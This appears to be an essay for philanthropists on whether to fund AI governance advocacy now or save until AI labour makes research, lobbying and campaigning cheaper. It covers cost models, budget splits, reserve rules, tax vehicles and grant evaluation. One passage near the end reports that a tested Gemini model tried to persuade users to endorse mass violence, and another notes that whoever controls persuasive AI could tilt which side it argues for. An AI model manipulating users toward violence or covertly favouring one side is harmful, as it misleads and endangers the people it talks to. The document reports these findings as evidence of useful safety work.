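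Participants in the 2026 debating experiments were paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will give a campaign that much time for free. At the £140 an hour the canvassers received, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33. If finding a willing voter costs £5, replacing the canvasser with AI cuts the total cost by 87%. If it costs £50, the cut is about 40%. The share of mass persuasion costs that AI can remove therefore depends mostly on the cost of getting someone's attention, and AI may raise that cost as more campaigns compete for attention.

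### Briefing, coalitions and negotiation

Whether officials listen depends partly on who is speaking. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, more than nine in ten staff said a constituent's visit could influence an undecided member. They said the same of an individually written email, but AI can now fake an email much more easily than a visit.

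Lobbyists' fees give a rough idea of what contacts are worth. A 2012 study by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. These lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost a powerful contact. Clients had evidently been paying about a quarter of the fee for that one relationship, and probably some of the rest for others.

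AI can write the memo for a meeting and predict the official's questions, but it can't promise that a union will support the bill or accept the blame if the memo is wrong. An official who has received accurate advice from someone for five years has a reason to trust that person on a technical point, even when there is no time to check it. A donor who starts funding advocacy in 2029 can buy excellent memos immediately, but the people they fund will still need time to earn officials' trust.

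Coalitions depend even more on people. AI can identify groups with shared interests, suggest wording they might all accept and keep track of who has agreed to what. But leaders have to risk their reputations by publicly allying with former opponents, and their members have to accept the alliance. The advocacy groups that helped bring California's safety bill back after its veto still had staff and allies from the first fight, and no amount of computing could have replaced those people quickly.

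Committees invite people to testify because of their experience or the groups they represent, and expect them to answer for what they say. AI can prepare the testimony and help the witness rehearse. In negotiations, AI can estimate which concessions each side would accept, but only people with authority over an organisation can commit it to a deal.

The need for democratic legitimacy also limits how far AI can replace human advocates. AI might draft a better rule for warehouse workers than their union would, but a legislator can take the union's support as evidence that workers accept the rule. If a billionaire used 10,000 AI analysts to write the bill, its opponents would tell voters.

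### Estimates for each task

The table shows estimates of how much of each task's cost AI could replace in late 2026 and in 2029, with middle values in brackets. The 2029 figures assume that AI will by then reliably do desk research as well as a good employee. All the figures are judgments, and the evidence is weakest for the lower rows.

| Task | Late 2026 | 2029 | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
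| Policy research | 40–60% (50%) | 70–95% (85%) | Choosing the question and noticing a wrong conclusion |
| Legal drafting | 40–60% (50%) | 70–90% (80%) | Legal checks and political compromises |
| Monitoring | 70–90% (80%) | 90–98% (95%) | Private information from officials |
| Comments and letters | 60–80% (70%) | 80–95% (90%) | Real constituents, and a plaintiff with standing |
| Mass persuasion | 20–60% (40%) | 30–80% (55%) | The main remaining cost is reaching people |
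| Briefing officials | 10–30% (20%) | 20–60% (40%) | Access and a record of good advice |
| Building coalitions | 5–15% (10%) | 10–30% (20%) | Trust between leaders and consent from members |
| Testifying | 10–30% (20%) | 20–40% (30%) | An invited witness who can answer for the evidence |
| Negotiating | 5–15% (10%) | 10–40% (25%) | Authority to make and keep promises |
| Voting | 0% | 0% | An elected legislator |

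A donor pays for whole projects, so the mix of tasks in each project matters. Suppose a research institute spends 70% of its budget on research and 10% each on monitoring, comments and briefing. A campaign for a bill spends 25% on briefing officials and 20% on coalitions. It spends 10% each on research, drafting, persuasion and negotiating, and 5% each on monitoring, letters and testifying. A third project spends 90% on building a coalition and 10% on briefing.

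A group that spends now can use today's AI, so a saver's only advantage from AI is its improvement during the wait. The next table accounts for this, and assumes that AI does its part of the work at a hundredth of the human cost and that savings double in three years.

| Project | Substitution share, late 2026 | Substitution share, 2029 | Cost today ÷ cost in 2029 | Spending now wins if surviving leverage is below |
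|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | 52% | 82% | 2.6 | 19% |
| Campaign for a bill | 31% | 49% | 1.4 | 37% |
| Coalition building | 11% | 22% | 1.1 | 44% |

Comparing AI in 2029 with people who use no AI today would make saving look better than it is. For the campaign, that comparison would put the threshold at 26% instead of 37%. The 37% threshold applies only if the group already uses AI, so a donor should ask applicants how they use it before accepting that their work can't wait.

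### Why campaigns speed up less than desk work

Replacing human labour with AI saves money, but it may save little time. Suppose a campaign for a law takes 20 months, six of which go to desk work such as research and drafting. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the campaign would still take 14 months. A saver who buys the labour in January 2029 would finish in March 2030 instead of September, which is soon enough for a vote in June 2030 but too late for one in December 2029.

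The time saved could be smaller, because staff often do research while they wait for a hearing. If two of the six months of research overlap with that wait, instant research shortens the campaign by only four months.

Fixed legislative calendars can also increase the time saved. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, starting in January, and members have to file most bills by early March. If advocates began six months of desk work in January 2029, they would miss the deadline and probably have to wait until 2031. With instant drafting, they could meet the deadline and might save two years. They would still need a sponsor who already trusted them and allies ready to act within weeks, so someone would have had to pay for the work of building those relationships before 2029.

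Officials' attention is harder to expand than the supply of analysis. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a world in which technology advances ten times as fast but people don't speed up. For decision-makers, it would be like living through the last century's changes while awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. A senator who had ten times as many urgent questions, and gave each a tenth of the thought, would make worse decisions. More reports from outside groups wouldn't help unless someone the senator trusted could say which ones to read.

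In an emergency, officials can set other work aside. In March 2020, Senate leaders introduced a Covid relief bill worth about $1 trillion, and the president signed it eight days later, after negotiations had roughly doubled its size. When politicians move that fast, desk work can be a large part of the remaining delay, so a group that can analyse each new draft overnight has an advantage. This is the best argument I can see that speed itself would matter in an AI crisis.

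It mainly helps groups that officials already call, though, because nobody has time during such a week to check whether a new organisation is reliable.

### When opponents buy the same labour

AI also makes advocacy work cheaper for opponents. Suppose one coalition spends $10 million on a bill, its opponents spend $30 million, and each side's influence equals its share of the total output. The smaller coalition then has 25% of the influence. If AI doubles its output and the opponents don't use AI, its share rises to 40%. If the opponents also double their output, its share returns to 25% and officials receive twice as much material as before.

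If the opponents gain more from AI than the donor does, the donor ends up worse off. If their output triples while the donor's doubles, the smaller coalition's share falls to 18%. This is a particular danger in AI governance because some opponents are the companies that build the models and keep the strongest for themselves.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds and controls persuasive AI could also favour one side of a contest by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. A donor who wants strict rules for AI companies would be buying labour from those same companies. Models that anyone can download offer some protection, but Mantell and Stewart report that these models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks in Epoch's October test.

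Major AI companies don't seem to think AI has made lobbyists unnecessary. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that their spending on lobbyists jumped in the third quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and tougher regulation became more likely. The companies have better access to AI than anyone else, and they still chose to pay for people. This doesn't prove that AI can't do the work, because the companies had more at stake than before.

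More output may also change policy less than either side of this debate expects. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak relationship between a side's resources and its success. Policy usually stayed as it was, partly because existing policy is easier to defend than to change.

Cheap labour can still help a side that was too poor to compete. A small charity may go from having no analysis of a state bill to having a good one, while a large company goes from ten analyses to twenty. The charity probably gains more. The simple model leaves out this advantage because it counts only each side's share of the output.

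If AI helps opponents exactly as much as it helps the donor, it gives the donor no advantage from waiting in a contested campaign. In that case, if savings double in three years, spending now is better when less than 50% of today's leverage will remain at the end of that period. The threshold is 37% if only the donor's costs fall.

### What would make saving more attractive

The estimates for briefing and negotiation could be far too low if officials come to rely on AI advisers. A legislator who asks an AI system to compare three bills may never need a lobbyist to explain them. Some offices may first use AI to answer their mail. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch on how constituents react to AI-written replies, and concludes that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. Once staff trust AI to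 answer letters, they may also let it summarise policy papers.

In that world, an outside group might influence officials by publishing careful evidence for their AI advisers to find. AI could do most of that work, and knowing the right people would matter less. Opponents would publish their own evidence and try to influence which sources the advisers relied on. How much this favours saving would depend on whether good advisers gave more weight to accuracy than to volume.

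AI might also help people reach agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for making deals before an intelligence explosion begins. Such a tool could examine both sides' private limits, look for terms that satisfy both and reveal nothing if it found none. In a 2024 study in *Science*, researchers at Google DeepMind had AI write statements meant to express a group's common ground. Participants preferred them to statements by human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The participants were members of the public discussing social and political questions, with no organisation to answer to. A union leader or minister would still have to persuade others to accept the deal.

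If AI could do 80% of the work of briefing officials and 60% of negotiating by 2029, the share of the whole campaign's work that it could do would rise from 49% to 63%. Spending now would then be better than saving only if less than 27% of today's leverage survived, down from 37%, provided that opponents didn't gain as much from AI. A donor who expects officials to adopt AI advisers quickly therefore has a better case for saving even a lobbying budget.

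Abundant AI research would favour saving more reliably than abundant AI advocacy would, because much research has no opponent trying to counter it. For example, legislators lack good tests for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, estimates of what different rules would cost, and ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement. If AI could do 98% of policy research by 2029, spending on the research institute now would beat saving only if less than 10% of today's leverage survived. On the middle estimate, that threshold is 19%.

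Some research will still be slow even then, such as the laboratory studies of biological risk that Anthropic's newer models overtook. AI can design such a study in minutes, but researchers still have to recruit participants and wait for the experiments to finish. A donor who wants results in 2029 may need to fund the laboratory work well before that, even if they save the money for analysing the results.

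## Dividing a budget between grants now and a reserve

Suppose an American donor has $100 million in an ordinary investment account and wants to spend all of it on AI governance. In December 2026 the donor is considering four options: a campaign for a state AI bill in 2027, seats on committees that write technical standards, political giving before the 2028 primaries, and a policy research team. The donor can fund each one now or keep the money until good AI labour can be bought.

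The break-even rule favours saving when the product of three numbers is above 1: the factor by which the savings grow, the factor by which costs fall, and the fraction of the donor's leverage that remains after the wait. Nobody knows when good AI labour will arrive, so the donor tries two dates, the end of 2028 (a two-year wait) and the start of 2032 (a five-year wait).

### Four options under six forecasts

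The table gives the inputs, with middle values in brackets.

| Option | How many times cheaper AI makes it | Surviving leverage, AI labour in 2028 | Surviving leverage, AI labour in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bill campaign | 1.35 | 18%–95% (43%) | 5%–90% (19%) |
| Standards seats | 1.14 | 16%–49% (30%) | 16%–49% (30%) |
| Political giving | 1 | 13%–50% (22%) | 33%–133% (59%) |
| Policy research team | 2.6 | 50%–78% (67%) | 0%–44% (17%) |

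The campaign figures use the earlier ranges for state laws and assume that a delayed law keeps 50% to 100% of its value, because the California and New York safety bills both got weaker before they became law. For standards, either wait would probably miss one edition, so the range is the same for both. The research figures assume that a team needs a year to become useful and that the outcome stays open for five to ten years.

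AI labour that arrives at the end of 2028 is too late for that year's elections, so the figures for political giving compare donating in 2028 with donating in 2032. The donor puts the chance that the next presidential term will be decisive at 60% if AI labour comes early and 20% if it comes late. Rival campaigns can buy the same labour, so the donor gains nothing from its lower price.

The next table gives the results at the middle values for three investment returns: none, doubling every three years, and growing tenfold in five years.

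| Option | 2028, no growth | 2028, doubling | 2028, tenfold | 2032, no growth | 2032, doubling | 2032, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bill campaign | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| Standards seats | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 3.4 |
| Political giving | 0.22 | 0.56 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.49 | 3.7 |
| Policy research team | 1.72 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.43 | 1.36 | 4.3 |

The answer for every option varies across the six columns. The investment return changes the answer most often. Going from no growth to tenfold growth reverses six of the eight comparisons, while moving the arrival of AI labour from 2028 to 2032 reverses four of twelve.

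The tenfold columns overstate the value of saving, though, because a boom in AI shares would also enrich other donors and the industry's lobbyists. If the boom doubled the price of influence again, the 2028 result would fall to 0.72 for the campaign and 0.70 for political giving, and spending now would be better for both.

The middle values are also very uncertain. If savings double every three years and AI labour arrives in 2028, spending now is better for standards seats (0.29 to 0.89) and saving is better for the research team (2.0 to 3.2) across the whole range of inputs. For the campaign (0.37 to 2.0) and political giving (0.31 to 1.3), either could be better, depending on the inputs. If AI labour arrives in 2032, either could be better for all four.

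METR's evidence from Anthropic makes the earlier date, 2028, look more likely. A donor who thinks 2028 is twice as likely as 2032, and expects savings to double every three years, gets weighted results of 0.72 for standards seats, 0.87 for political giving, 0.88 for the campaign and 2.3 for research. These results favour paying for the first three on time and saving most of the research money.

### Turning the results into a budget

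The rule compares each option with the same option later, so it can't tell the donor how much each deserves. That depends mostly on how much good work is available to fund. One possible division is:

| Use | Amount | When the donor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for bills in two states | $8 million | 2027 |
| 14 experts on standards committees for three years | $4 million | 2027–2029 |
| A core research team of eight | $6 million | 2027–2029 |
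| New organisations, training and relationships | $12 million | 2027–2029 |
| Political giving | $20 million | Mostly late 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Reserve | $50 million | When an agreed event occurs |

The result for campaigns is close to 1, but it leaves out the staff and allies that a campaign keeps for the next one. Research can mostly wait, but the donor funds eight researchers now because someone will have to choose questions for the AI systems in 2029 and catch the systems' mistakes. Those people need to know the subject and the officials by then.

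In October 2025 the adviser Zach Stein-Perlman wrote, in reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, that some gifts to politicians and political action committees seemed five times as effective as gifts to the best advocacy organisations. Stein-Perlman published no calculation with the figure, so it's a reason to ask for advice but a poor basis for moving the whole budget.

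This plan spends $50 million by the end of 2029. That is half the budget, the top of Manifund's range. For a donor with $1 billion, the same grants would be 5%, MacAskill's figure. Manifund and MacAskill may disagree less about today's grants than it seems from their percentages, because the amount of good work available doesn't grow with the donor's fortune.

### Spending that keeps later money usable

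A reserve is worth little if nobody can use it well. Suppose the $50 million has doubled by 2029, but existing groups can use only $30 million of it well, and each further dollar does a third as much good. The donor could spend $3 million now on a new organisation that might be able to use another $20 million well by 2029.

If the organisation succeeds, $20 million of the reserve achieves its full value instead of a third of it, a gain equivalent to $13.3 million. If the donor saves the $3 million instead of founding the organisation, it grows to $6 million but joins the part of the reserve that does only a third as much good, so it is worth $2 million. Founding the organisation is therefore better if its chance of success is above 15% (2 ÷ 13.3), so the spending would still be worthwhile even if most such organisations failed.

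Training works similarly. In 2025, people who wanted to research AI policy could choose from more than ten fellowships, but no equivalent programme trained people to advocate for AI safety. A donor could pay experienced lobbyists to take on apprentices, some of whom would know the relevant officials by 2029.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives examples of what such work costs. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600 to run groups in which about 130 organisations share information and plan joint responses to events such as a major model release. Two other organisations had handed their own coordination groups to Future Matters because they couldn't keep them going. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge argues that defending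 these institutions costs far less than rebuilding them later. This is plausible, but Founders Pledge gives no figures, and a donor should ask how likely the institutions are to be cut without the grant.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, campaigned for a federal law that would license the most advanced AI systems. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to improve the safety provisions of draft bills. A former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much difference the group had made.

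The centre's director searched public staff pages and counted 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. This leaves out the centre's own ten staff, and counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. The director had an interest in the result and kept the list private, but the count would have to be very wrong for advocates to outnumber researchers.

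Spending figures also suggest that advocacy was underfunded, though they can't establish it, because nobody knows what share advocacy should get. One rough estimate put direct advocacy at about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports that the largest AI safety advocacy organisation spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million. This compares one organisation with a whole industry, but adding a few more groups of the same size would hardly narrow the gap. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* blames funders for treating repeated outreach as redundant, although people usually need to hear an argument many times before they accept it.

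Funders had reasons to be cautious. The centre had hired too fast, some employees didn't suit their jobs, and two founding members left early. Bad advocacy can also make an issue partisan or help pass a law that is hard to fix, whereas a bad research paper usually just wastes money.

Good applicants were also scarce, according to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre policy groups, but that years of searching had found only a few worth funding. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy's main donor had little interest in funding such work, which discouraged people from starting groups. Both could be right, because people rarely leave a good job to found an organisation that they expect nobody to fund. A funder who waits for applications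 will therefore see few good ones.

The closure is better evidence that advocacy groups are fragile than that this one deserved more money. Its staff had to find other jobs, and a donor who arrives in 2029 can't buy back two years of contact with congressional offices. Advocacy has attracted much more money since then, so the donor shouldn't assume the shortage of 2025 persists everywhere. Before funding a campaign, the donor should ask which jobs the campaign can't fill with the money it has.

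### Rules for the reserve

Without rules, a reserve tends to stay where it is. The donor should write down in advance which events will release money:

- A legislature schedules a vote on a bill that the donor's advisers have already studied.
- The European Commission requests standards for general-purpose models or opens the review of its code of practice.
- AI systems complete ten sample policy projects as well as a good employee would, at a tenth of the cost. The donor repeats this test every six months.
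- After a serious incident, legislators ask the donor's grantees for proposals.
- January 2030 arrives. From then on, the donor pays out at least a fifth of the original reserve every year.

The last rule matters most for someone who believes AI labour will arrive soon, because it limits the cost of being wrong.

Decisions also have to be quick. AI safety groups often wait three to six months for a funder's answer, which is too slow for an opportunity like September's Senate talks on AI. The donor could appoint three people, at least one of whom has worked in a legislature, and let any two release up to $2 million within three days. Larger grants could take two weeks. The panel should agree terms with likely recipients beforehand and make one small grant a year through this three-day process to test how long payment takes.

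The donor should keep about $10 million of the reserve in cash. AI shares could fall just when a crisis makes the money useful, because an AI incident might alarm legislators and frighten investors.

### Accounts that can pay for lobbying

Money in an ordinary account can fund anything the law lets an individual support, including super PACs. Moving it elsewhere narrows the choice.

According to the Congressional Research Service, advocacy organisations registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby without limit, and can also campaign in elections if that isn't their main activity. Gifts to them aren't tax-deductible, however. *Stop donating to AI safety research* calculates the value of the lost deduction for someone who earns $5 million a year and gives $1 million in cash to a charity. The first $25,000 earns no tax relief and the rest earns 35%, so the gift costs the donor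 $658,750. For this donor, a dollar given to an advocacy organisation therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to a charity to make up for the lost deduction. The calculation is different for gifts of shares.

A private foundation can't pay for lobbying directly, but the foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies if there is no agreement to earmark the money for lobbying, according to the Council on Foundations' *Rules of Advocacy & Lobbying*. It may also fund a specific project that includes lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, its grants for the project in a given year can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a $1 million project includes $300,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $700,000. Many new groups begin as projects inside a larger charity. According to Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule*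 (2023), general support can't pay for these projects, so they need project grants.

The charity that receives the money has its own limit on lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes a test that most charities can choose, which lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying and a smaller share of anything above that, up to $1 million in total. A charity with a $5 million budget can spend $400,000. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over four years.

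Donor-advised funds are less useful here because most don't give to advocacy organisations. Some belong to public foundations, which can follow the private foundations' grant rules if they have chosen the same spending test, according to Alliance for Justice's *How can foundations support policy change*. If such a foundation earmarks a grant for lobbying, the money counts as lobbying by both the foundation and the charity.

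A sensible split for this donor is to put $30 million of the reserve in a foundation, mainly for later research, and to keep the other $20 million in an ordinary account for lobbying. The $20 million for elections also has to stay outside charities.

### If the donor has a change of heart

Someone who saves for years may stop wanting to give. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the money has a 90% chance of still being available after two years and a 77% chance after five. For standards seats, with AI labour in 2032 and savings doubling every three years, multiplying by the five-year chance lowers the result from 1.08 to 0.84, which makes spending now the better choice.

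Forethought's remedy, an irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation, would suit the $30 million for research. It would suit money for lobbying and elections less well, because foundations are limited in what they can fund. The donor might also learn something by 2029 that makes the original purpose look foolish, and trustees can change their minds. The foundation's constitution should therefore fix the aim, let a large majority of trustees change the methods, and set a closing date.

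For the $20 million in an ordinary account, the donor can publish a pledge that states the amount and the date. A pledge is easier to break than a transfer is to reverse, but other people will know if the donor breaks it.

### Common errors and their warning signs

The easiest mistake is to call every grant urgent. A donor can spot this by checking whether the grants labelled urgent are tied to a dated event, such as a vote, deadline or appointment. If most are not, the label has become meaningless. By contrast, Founders Pledge's $200,000 grant to Apart Research was tied to a date anyone could check. It funded a six-month project to develop tests for the EU AI Office before the office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

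Donors also take credit for wins that would have happened anyway. Suppose a bill had a 60% chance of passing without the grant and 65% with it. The bill will probably pass and the donor will take credit, but the grant added only five percentage points to its chances. Signs that a grant may have made little difference include a sponsor who had already secured the votes and several other funders who claim the same victory.

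Another error is to give organisations more money than they can use well. The signs are vacancies that stay open for months, new managers who have never managed anyone, and unspent cash that builds up while work falls behind. The grantmaker can be overstretched too. Founders Pledge's five grants averaged about $232,000, so a donor making grants of that average size would need about 130 of them to spend the $30 million set aside here for grants by 2029.

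Savers can make a similar mistake by having no plan to spend. A saver is probably just investing if they can't name the next three likely recipients, haven't tested AI on policy work in the past six months, or postpone the release date every time markets rise.

### What to check after a year

Before paying, the donor should write down the results it expects and give the grantee a copy. The Center for AI Policy's director complained that funders had never told the group how many meetings, press citations or changes to bills they expected. The donor's forecast should also include the chance of success without the grant, since that's hard to reconstruct honestly once the donor knows the result.

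By December 2027, the donor can check which clauses of the state bills came from the campaign's drafts, and whether the sponsors would work with the campaigners again. For the standards seats, the useful figures are how many experts have joined a committee and how many of their proposed changes appear in the text. For the new organisations, they are how many posts have been filled, how many staff have stayed, and how much money has come from other funders. Counts of reports or meetings are easier to collect but much less informative.

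Some grants produce results that outsiders can measure. In one case that Founders Pledge reports, the research nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

A year without a victory may mean little. If four campaigns each have a 30% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that all four fail is 24%. The donor should be more worried if the grantees have also lost their allies or can't explain what they would do differently.

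The check should also cover the reserve. The donor can compare its return with the forecast, find out whether lobbyists and standards experts have become more expensive, and see how much of the sample policy work AI can now do. The donor should then rerun the break-even calculation with the new figures. If the savings have lost value and influence has become more expensive, it may be better to spend some of the reserve on the next year's grants.
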